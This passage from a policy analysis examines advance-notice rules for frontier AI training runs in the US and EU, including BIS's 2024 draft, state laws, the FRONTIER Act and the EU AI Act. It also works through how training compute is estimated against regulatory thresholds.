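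Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". A government may well hesitate to disclose the location of a plant that another state might bomb, and Iran had said it built Fordow because it feared such an attack. But inspectors can't inspect a plant without knowing where it is. Anyone who demands sensitive locations therefore needs to protect that information well enough that owners will disclose it.

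### Two notices for a new chemical

The US Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to submit a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it first manufactures or imports a new chemical commercially, so nobody has to establish when the company decided to do so. The notice gives the chemical's identity, its intended uses, the expected production over the first three years, and what the company knows about exposure and health effects.

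Intention matters earlier, when a company is trying to find out whether its chemical is new. Part of the EPA's inventory is secret because manufacturers have claimed their products' identities as trade secrets. If a company shows a bona fide (genuine) intent to manufacture or import a chemical, the agency will check whether the secret part lists it. Without that condition, a competitor could submit one formula after another to learn what its rivals were making.

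To show this intent, the EPA's regulations require a company to supply:

- a signed statement that it intends to make or import the chemical for commercial purposes;
- the exact chemical identity and a spectrum, a laboratory measurement that helps to confirm it;
- a description of its research so far, including the year it began and any trials in a pilot plant;
- the main intended use, the most probable manufacturing process and the site;
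- the month and year in which it expects to file a premanufacture notice if the chemical turns out to be new.

The EPA normally answers within 30 days of receiving a complete request. A research history that names a starting year and a pilot plant is harder to invent than a signed statement. A chemical company working alone has to point to its own past work because it has no other party's signature to show, as a merging company does. The test is therefore a useful model for any plan that an organisation forms by itself.

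An important limit of the model is that it relies on the company wanting to pass the test. The company gathers the evidence itself because it gets an answer in return. If the same evidence triggered a burden, the company would have a reason to describe its pilot plant as an experiment and leave the filing date blank. An authority could still ask about the same facts, but it would have to obtain the records itself instead of waiting for the company to provide them.

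A company can make small quantities of a new chemical solely for research and development without filing a premanufacture notice, provided that a technically qualified person supervises the work and the company evaluates the risks and warns the people exposed to them. The regulations define a small quantity as no more than is reasonably necessary for the research. They set no limit in kilograms, but a company that makes more than 100 kilograms a year must keep additional records. The exemption spares chemists a 90-day wait for every compound they try. It suits substances whose danger grows with the number of people exposed, but it would suit an altered virus badly, because even the first small batch could be dangerous.

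Once a company starts manufacturing a chemical for sale, it has 30 days to send the EPA a notice of commencement with the chemical's identity, the site and the date of first production. The agency learns from the notice which plans went ahead, and adds the chemical to the inventory. Other companies can then generally make it without filing a premanufacture notice, unless the EPA has restricted it.

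The Act sets no deadline for starting, so a chemical company can finish its review, wait for a customer and begin much later, when the EPA's assessment may be out of date. A drafter could fix this by making the first notice expire, as a merger notice does after a year. The second notice can arrive up to 30 days after work starts. That delay matters little for a chemical that a plant will produce for years, but a three-week project could end before the notice arrives.

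## Notice rules written for AI training so far

The closest the United States has come to requiring advance notice of AI training is a draft regulation from September 2024, which never took effect. A European Union rule now in force can require notice before a training run ends, but it is unclear how far the rule covers models that the developer does not release. Most other laws, bills and agreements since 2023 set duties that apply later, usually when a model is released.

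### Executive Order 14110 and the first survey

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models" (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023). The requirement also covered companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" such models, so some reports would come before training began.

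The order defined such a model partly by size, at least tens of billions of parameters, and partly by danger. The model had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or be easy to modify so that it would. A company can't measure that before training, so until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the order applied the duty to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A company has to estimate how much computing it will need before it starts, so it can compare its plan with the threshold without predicting what the model will be able to do.

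The reports had to cover three main subjects: what training the company was doing or planning and how it protected that training against sophisticated attackers, who owned and held the model weights, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. In these tests, people deliberately look for dangerous or faulty behaviour. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power, even if they never trained a model on it.

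BIS, the Commerce bureau that also runs export licensing, began by sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. A survey can start quickly, but it reaches only the companies that officials already know about. The answers are confidential unless the President decides that withholding them would harm national defence, so outsiders can't tell whether any company disclosed a training run before starting it.

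### A forecast every quarter

BIS then drafted a standing rule and published it in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024. Anyone covered would have had to notify the bureau if they were conducting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to do so within six months. The draft covered American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. It dropped the danger test from the trigger, so any AI model counted if the run was large enough. The definition of a dual-use foundation model affected only the questions that BIS would ask afterwards. BIS planned a separate survey for biological models.

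The same duty applied to acquiring or building a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second and very fast internal connections. A cluster of exactly that size would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations at full speed. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so a month is more realistic. The cluster notice was a useful second warning, because a company has to order chips and find a building long before it starts training, and other people see these preparations.

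The draft combined a forecast declaration with a notice-only rule. Companies would report their plans in advance on fixed dates, as chemical plants do, but could start training whenever they liked.

| Step | Deadline in the draft |
|---|---|
| Notify BIS of current and planned activities | 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January |
| Answer BIS's questions about them | 30 calendar days after receiving the questions |
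| Correct an incomplete notice or answer | 14 calendar days after BIS points out the gap |
| Answer follow-up questions | 7 calendar days, unless BIS grants an extension |
| Confirm that there is nothing to report | Each quarterly date, for seven quarters after the last notice |

The first notice could be very short, since it only had to identify the activities planned for the next six months. BIS would then send detailed questions on security, ownership of the weights, test results and other safety matters. Splitting the duty this way is sensible, because a company can say that a large run is coming long before it can describe the finished model. However, the draft did not require the first notice to include other details, such as a start date, an expected amount of computing or a location, so a company could have waited for BIS to request them.

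The requirement to file "nothing to report" for seven quarters is one of the better ideas in the draft. Without it, officials couldn't tell whether a company that went silent after its first large run had stopped training at that scale or just stopped filing. The requirement meant that a company hiding a later run would have had to make a false statement every quarter for almost two years. But the duty began only after a first notice, so it would not have exposed a company that had never filed.

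Because the draft set fixed reporting dates, a company that decided on 16 April to begin a run on 1 May could have waited until 15 July to report it, by which time the run might have been over. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by requiring a supplementary notice five days before any added activity, and BIS could easily have done the same. The draft also did not require companies to notify BIS when a run began, so BIS would have learned which planned runs had gone ahead only from a later quarterly filing or by asking.

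BIS did not define "plans", the most important word in the draft. The draft does define "knowledge", which, as in the export rules, includes awareness of a high probability, but the word appears nowhere in the duties themselves. BIS may have meant that a company plans a run once it knows that one is highly probable, or the definition may be left over from an earlier draft. The order's phrase "demonstrating an intent" points to outward signs, such as a contract for chips or a job advertisement, whereas "plans" could cover an idea that a research director has not yet shared or acted on.

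BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork. If 15 companies had filed, each would have spent about 333 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The estimate may be low, since companies would also have needed lawyers and security staff to check the answers, but the burden looks small next to the cost of a cluster of that size. In 2024 all or virtually all models in use were below the threshold, so the rule was aimed almost entirely at future training runs.

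BIS also acknowledged that the information would be extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. But under the draft, companies would send their notices to an ordinary government email address. A list of every large training run planned in the country for the next six months would be a valuable target for foreign intelligence services, so BIS needed a more secure way to collect and store the notices before the rule took effect.

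### The Defense Production Act and the end of the draft

Biden's order relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act because no statute dealt with AI training directly. Section 705 lets the government demand information from companies, including for studies of what American industry can contribute to national defence. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the President could direct industry to supply the armed forces.

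Republican politicians and free-market groups objected that a law about military production did not authorise the Commerce Department to supervise the safety of a commercial technology. BIS had tried to meet this objection in the draft by arguing that makers of aircraft, signals intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software were already building AI into their products. It said the government therefore needed to know which models were coming, whether they were reliable and whether an enemy could sabotage them. It added that the defence industry had to prepare for adversaries who used such models.

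BIS had the strongest case for asking which models companies planned to build, since that is close to an ordinary question about industrial capacity. Its case was weaker for asking for tests of whether a model could copy itself or help someone make a biological weapon. Those are mainly questions about public safety, and the same reasoning could make almost any dangerous product a defence matter. The objectors could also point to the length of the duty. BIS had long surveyed particular industries, but the draft had to create what its heading calls special requirements for "on-going reporting". A narrow notice of planned runs would probably have been easier to defend in court than the full set of questions.

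The choice of statute also limited the kind of rule BIS could write. Section 705 grants the power to obtain information, so BIS could use it to require notice, but making a company wait or stopping a training run would require a different law.

No court had ruled on the objection when President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under it. BIS had not issued a final rule, and AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the draft as proposed but never enacted. The draft cites the revoked order as one of its legal authorities, so BIS couldn't adopt it unchanged. A later administration could revive most of the text under the draft's other authorities, but would face the same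 unanswered question about the Defense Production Act.

### What the states require

In 2024, before BIS published its draft, California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol before they began training a very large model, and to send the state's attorney general a redacted copy. This would have given the state rough advance notice, although the protocol did not have to include the date of the training run. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

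A year later, California did adopt a law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has been in force since January 2026. It applies to anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model, for which the developer has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. The reference to intention is useful because it covers a company halfway through a run that has not yet reached the threshold. But a company still planning its first large run has no duties under the law until training begins.

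Even a company that qualifies doesn't have to announce its next training run. It must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it deploys the model. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Officials could learn of a powerful model from those summaries months before the public does, but only after the company has trained it and begun to assess its use.

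New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to bring its text close to California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and puts an office within the state's financial regulator in charge of overseeing large developers. It doesn't require notice of a planned training run either. Illinois's law also leaves out planned training, according to the American Enterprise Institute's description.

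The legislatures probably had practical reasons for starting so late. A state can easily justify requiring companies to inform its residents about a product they will use, but it has a weaker claim to know about a computing project that may take place in another state. A release is also public, so officials can see when a company has missed a report.

### Voluntary review before release

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Its opening section credits his administration with "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden's had placed on developers (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). But the order also gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework under which developers would engage with the government before releasing a model, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues' *President Trump Signs Executive Order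 Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The government would receive access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before wider release, the Washington Examiner reports in *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026).

The review bears little resemblance to the standard 30-day waiting period for a merger. A company may decline to take part, and "up to" 30 days sets a maximum but no minimum. The review also comes after the most expensive stage of the work. Testers can learn much more from a finished model than from a plan, but an official who first hears about a model at that point can't advise on how to protect it during training, and a thief could have stolen the weights before the review began.

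*Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to the government, describes the order as prohibiting any new mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing models. If that is right, the order rules out prior approval, and probably a notice-and-wait rule as well, since a compulsory wait is close to preclearance. A notice-only rule is harder to classify as licensing, preclearance or permitting, because the developer would not need anyone's agreement. The order binds only the executive branch, so Congress could still impose any of these requirements by law.

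More than five weeks after the deadline, the agencies had not published the framework. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) sent to Trump on 9 September, urged him to release it and objected to a confidential process for giving the government priority access. Some secrecy about particular models is reasonable, but there is much less reason to hide the rules. While the rules are secret, a developer outside the group can't prepare to take part, and nobody outside it can tell whether officials ask about training plans as well as finished models.

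The administration next turned to promises from the companies. On 29 September Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, says the four commitments centre on independent audits and internal controls, and calls the arrangement self-regulatory.

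The accord had no dates until a meeting on 3 December between the companies and the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company then agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

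None of these commitments requires a company to tell the government about a training run, even its largest. They could still make a later notice rule easier to apply, because a safety team and an outside auditor will need to know what the company is about to train, and their records would help show when it made its plans.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The bill, H.R. 9925, has five original cosponsors, including the Republican Scott Franklin and the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte drew the bill from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

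The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, borrows California's phrase and covers an entity that has "trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model. It sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. The table shows the main reports that the bill would require and how much each could reveal about a future training run.

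| Duty | Who owes it | When | What officials could learn about a future run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | Large developers | Before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, after a period of grace | Which company to ask |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | No later than deployment | Nothing, because the model is finished |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, unless they agree another schedule | Little, because it concerns models already in use |
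| Report by an independent assessor | Very large developers | At least every six months | Possibly something, because the assessor can demand internal records |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that an incident occurred | Nothing |

A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a disclosure statement, and developing in breach of this rule would cost $10,000 a day. The statement contains only the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts, so it gives no notice of particular training runs. The company renews it every year, or sooner if that information changes or a frontier model changes hands. A developer with a current statement could therefore start any number of runs without filing again.

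The statement would also come too late for a newcomer. A company becomes a frontier developer only by starting to train a frontier model, and it must file within 90 days of qualifying as a large frontier developer, or within a year of the bill's enactment if that is later. Its first large run could be finished by then. The bill's definitions make this worse by leaving out California's words about the computing power a developer "intends to use" and describing a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company 60 per cent of the way through its first run could argue that it doesn't have a frontier model yet. The words "initiated the training of" suggest that Obernolte meant to include such a company, but a court would have to choose between the two phrases.

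Section 8 would give the government a much stronger power than any American AI law has so far. The Secretary of Commerce could order a company to suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary finds that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk mainly as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons assistance, an autonomous attack or crime, or loss of control. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, and renewals would require new findings. The penalty for disobeying could reach $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

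The Secretary could thus stop a training run but would have no reliable way of knowing that a company was about to start one. The independent assessors would help, because they must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours of identifying it, but only very large developers have to retain an assessor. A company that had spent $3 billion on AI would have an annual audit of whether it followed its own safety framework, and its next run might fall between two audits. The bill already creates a disclosure statement, and adding a line for planned runs, with a duty to update it, would fill most of this gap.

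The states might not be able to fill the gap. Section 9 would bar them from imposing new substantive duties on developers to disclose the "characteristics, capabilities, training, or deployment" of a model when the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk. That ban would almost certainly cover a state law requiring notice of dangerous training runs. The effect on California's existing law is less clear, because the bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such rules but applies only to "new" obligations.

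Section 8 would also become the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like a response to improvised measures such as the June letter about Mythos and Fable. But it might not have prevented that letter, because Commerce relied on the risk of diversion instead.

The FRONTIER Act is not law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress doesn't pass the act before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

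### A pause until there is a regulator

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the most restrictive approach. In September 2026 they announced a forthcoming bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, adds that the regulator would be a new cabinet-level agency and that the pause would last until the agency was running and had set up processes for reviewing models.

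The agency would monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", presumably including training. Companies that broke the ban or the pause would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The summary doesn't define "advanced AI", so a developer can't tell from it which training runs would have to stop.

A notice would have little purpose during a pause, since nobody could lawfully start. It could matter afterwards, depending on whether the agency conducted its reviews before training or before release. The long wait for a pathogen review panel suggests the transition could be slow, since building a new cabinet department would take longer than appointing a panel. Sanders and Casar would probably accept a long delay, because they regard the activity as too dangerous to continue without rules. A legislator who wants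 training to continue under supervision would have to set up the reviewer first.

### Europe's two-week rule

The EU's AI Act comes closest, among rules now in force, to requiring advance notice of training. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, if the models carry "systemic risk", meaning that their effects could be serious across the European market. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

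Under Article 52(1), the provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The quoted words can make the notice due before the model meets the condition. The reason, according to Recital 112 in the Act's explanatory introduction, is that training such a model takes a great deal of planning, including allocating computing resources in advance, so a provider can know before training is complete that its model will pass the threshold.

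The Commission went further in section 2.3.2 of its July 2025 guidelines. It expects a provider to estimate the total computation before starting the large pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large, varied body of data. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider knows the model will meet the condition, and the two weeks begin. The guidelines set out the Commission's reading of the Act, but only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret it with final authority.

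This is a notice-only rule, and the notice doesn't have to arrive before training starts. A provider that made its estimate the day before a run would still meet the two-week deadline if it filed 13 days into the run. If the provider had reserved the chips six months earlier for a run of known size, the Commission could argue that the deadline had passed long before. The Act doesn't specify whose knowledge counts or how certain it must be, much as BIS left "plans" undefined.

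The provider must include enough information to show that the model meets the condition. It may also argue that its model, exceptionally, does not carry systemic risk despite the amount of computation used to train it. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to complete a written safety framework within four weeks of the notice. This makes the notice more useful than a bare registration, because officials know when to expect the next document.

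The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines. If it learns of a model nobody has reported, it can also designate the model as one with systemic risk. It can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market, but the Act gives it no express power to halt a training run.

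### Models in training and models kept inside

Several of the Act's provisions seem to conflict with requiring notice during training. Article 3(63) excludes from the term "general-purpose AI model" any model used for research, development or prototyping before it is placed on the market, which covers a model still in training. Article 3(3) defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market, and the owner of an unfinished model has not yet done the latter. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Read literally, these provisions mean that until a model is released, it is not a general-purpose AI model and has no provider to send the notice.

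That reading is hard to accept when a company intends to sell its model in Europe. Developers normally finish most of the training before release, so the model would already have met the condition when the duty began, and the words "will be met" would be almost redundant. Recital 112 would make no sense either, since it assumes that providers will know before training is complete whether their model will pass the threshold. Article 52(1) is better read as requiring anyone training a model for the European market to report it once they know it will pass the threshold, although the heavier duties come later.

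The argument is much weaker for a model that its developer does not plan to release. "Will be met" refers to a general-purpose AI model in the Act's sense, and a model that never reaches the market may never become one. Recital 97 supports this, since it would exempt a company's own model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could rely on that passage if it used a model only to help its own researchers, but not if it ran a customer service with an unreleased model.

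Many cases will fall in between, because companies often don't decide on a release until they have seen what a model can do. A developer could honestly have no plan to sell the model in Europe when training begins, use it internally for several months, and then decide to launch it there. On the narrow reading, the Commission would have no right to a notice until that decision. The developer also controls when it decides, so it can delay notice, as a government can by postponing formal approval of a nuclear plant. A company that wanted to avoid early notice might leave the European launch out of its project documents.

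Some of the risks that justify a notice don't depend on a sale. Someone can steal the weights of an internal model, and a model that can find security flaws can do so whether or not it has customers. The EU's definitions are tied to the market because its rule is part of a law about products on a market. A drafter who wants to cover internal models should put the duty on whoever trains the model and state that it applies regardless of any plan to release. BIS's draft did this. It didn't mention a market and would have covered a company that trained a model and never showed it to anyone.

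The public can see little of how the European duty works in practice. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets, but it doesn't require publication of the notices. Neither providers nor the Commission appear to have published any. A list of models would not show how the duty works unless it also gave the date of each notice and the date training began.

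## Deciding which training runs must be notified

A developer has to be able to tell whether a training run requires notice before the run begins. This rules out many sensible measures of danger, because they depend on testing a model that does not exist yet. Legislators and researchers have suggested four main kinds of threshold, which a rule can combine.

| Threshold | Can the developer know it before training? | Main argument for it | Main argument against it |
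|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, roughly | It tends to rise with capability, and a developer can calculate it from its plans | Better methods produce equally capable models with less of it |
| The developer's spending or revenue | Yes, from its accounts | It covers all of a company's runs at once | A newcomer may have little revenue or past spending |
| Predicted capability | Only as a forecast | It is closest to the danger itself | The developer makes the forecast, and it may be wrong |
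| Use of AI to build the next model | In part | It may warn officials that progress is about to speed up | Nobody has agreed what counts |

### Calculating the size of a run

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains two ways to estimate training compute. The first uses the hardware:

compute = number of processors × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

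The share matters because processors spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another.

Suppose a company plans to train a model on 50,000 processors, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about that of Nvidia's H100 chip. It expects to achieve 40 per cent of the peak. Together the processors would perform 50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or about 1.73 × 10²⁴ a day. The run would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations on day 6 and the American threshold of 10²⁶ on day 58. The cluster's theoretical maximum is 5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, half the level at which BIS's 2024 draft would have required a notice about the cluster itself.

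The second method uses the model's architecture. For many language models, a developer can use a short formula:

compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. About two of these are used to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. In one of the Commission's examples, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. A model with a trillion parameters would reach 10²⁶ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

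The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so a developer that entered the full number would overstate the total compute. The hardware method avoids that problem, but it depends on a good estimate of how efficiently the processors will run.

The Commission accepts any method if the provider believes the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. If a company reports 8 × 10²⁵, the actual total may therefore be between 5.6 × 10²⁵ and 1.04 × 10²⁶. In the example, the company would plan to stop after about 46 days, but would still pass 10²⁶ if its engineers achieved 52 per cent of peak speed instead of 40.

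A run estimated at more than about 7.7 × 10²⁵ could exceed the American threshold. A drafter can address this by requiring notice whenever the top of the estimate's range is above the threshold. The Commission instead tells providers whose estimates fall below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute use, and to notify it if the total will exceed the threshold. This gives the regulator an accurate record, but the notice arrives during the run.

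### The argument for using compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute as the measure for thresholds mainly on practical grounds. A developer can estimate it before training, and outsiders such as the cloud companies that rent out processors can confirm it without learning how the model works. More compute has generally produced more capable models, so a developer that cuts a run short to avoid a rule usually gets a weaker model. Compute is also expensive, so most small developers stay below a high threshold.

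They accept that compute is a crude measure of capability and an even cruder one of risk. They would use it as a first filter to decide which models a regulator should look at, then rely mostly on tests of the finished model to decide what precautions it needs. Such a filter suits a notice rule well because its mistakes do fairly little harm there. Filing an unnecessary notice takes some staff time, while waiting for an unnecessary licence could delay a company by months.

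The filter can also miss relevant training runs, and compute is only a rough guide to capability. xAI's Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, but assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its competitors' better training methods.

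### Leading models below 10²⁶

The strongest evidence against a threshold of 10²⁶ operations came on 4 December 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that set performance records, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. The forum user backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic later clarified that this count includes the training after the first long stage. Anthropic could therefore have released most of its 2026 models without giving notice under a rule set at 10²⁶, the threshold in California's law and the FRONTIER Act.

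"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and a commenter in the same thread guesses that the largest models, Fable and Mythos, used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, the threshold would still have covered the models that worried the US government in June. The commenter also points out that the numerical precision behind Anthropic's figure is unclear. Processors can do more operations per second if each number has fewer digits, so a count of operations means little unless everyone counts the same way. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, and other drafters should adopt that rule or explicitly choose another.

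Developers also need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined many tests into a single scale to compare models from different years, and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. On the example cluster, the 58-day run would shrink to about ten days and then to less than two.

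However, a single yearly figure may mislead, because some new methods help large runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the invented example of a technique that improves efficiency by a tenth in a run of 10²⁰ operations and fourfold in one of 10²⁵. Small developers may therefore catch up more slowly than the sixfold estimate implies. The estimate is a good reason to review a threshold often, but it is too unreliable to use in a formula that lowers the threshold automatically.

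### Too many models and too few

As processors get cheaper, more ordinary models will exceed a fixed threshold, even as better methods let capable models stay below it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time.

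David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, makes a similar objection to a bill that Anthropic drafted, which would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. He argues that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In November he added that the threshold, which he put at about a hundredth of the compute used for leading models, could raise smaller developers' costs and so help the better-funded laboratories, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports.

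Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens the second argument. If some record-setting models used less than 10²⁶, then 10²⁵ is much closer to the frontier than Sacks suggested. His worry about smaller companies is more persuasive, since the number of models above 10²⁵ will probably keep growing. But it is a stronger objection to costly duties such as audits than to a short notice. At present, 10²⁵ looks like the better choice for notice alone, and a legislature could reserve the heavier duties for a smaller group.

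Officials should be able to raise or lower the threshold, whatever the starting figure. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission adjust its threshold to account for better algorithms and hardware. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary at the Commerce Department would have to review the threshold at least every two years and consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are usually a reason to lower it. But the under secretary could only raise the threshold, and Congress would have to pass another law to lower it.

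A legislature could instead tie the threshold to the largest run so far, for example by covering every run at least a tenth as large. The number of covered runs would then stay more manageable as the industry grew. But developers seldom publish the size of their runs, so a company could not tell whether its own run was covered. The regulator could address this by publishing an updated threshold each year, based on the sizes reported in the notices.

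### Which operations count

Developers now train a model in several stages. Pre-training comes first and teaches it to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks such as writing code, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Fine-tuning adapts the model further, often many times. If a rule counts only one of these stages, a company can stay below the threshold without training any less.

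In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in pre-training. They argued that the research linking compute to performance had measured pre-training, and that later training usually added only about 1 per cent more compute, or about 14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Developers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so measuring again each time would be impractical. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that improvements after pre-training could raise capabilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute would.

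Later models support that last point. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index, Radar Digital reports. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Across the industry, the best scores on another index, which combines many tests, have risen almost twice as fast since about April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. It notes that the change roughly coincides with the industry's turn to reinforcement learning.

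These scores show that some of the most important changes happen after pre-training. They do not measure how much compute the later stages used, and a developer may get a large gain from a small amount. But a rule limited to pre-training would miss those changes and encourage companies to shift more of their training to the later stages. The EU and the FRONTIER Act both count reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, which is now the better approach.

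Counting the compute from every stage also covers runs that a company splits into parts. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10²⁵ operations on pre-training, 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning and 2 × 10²⁵ on fine-tuning. No stage would reach a threshold of 10²⁶ operations if counted separately, but the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, even after release. If a developer combines the weights of several models, it must add up the compute used to train them.

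This broad definition creates a different gap, because further training does not turn a model into a new one. Once a provider has notified the Commission of a model, it could double the compute and perhaps never file again. A drafter could require a fresh notice each time the total training compute doubles. This would cover major retraining without requiring a filing for every small update, which Heim and Koessler opposed on practical grounds.

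The Commission also had to decide what to do with computing that improves a model indirectly:

- A developer that generates private training data with an AI model must count that work, including the data it throws away. If it generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it counts all 100.
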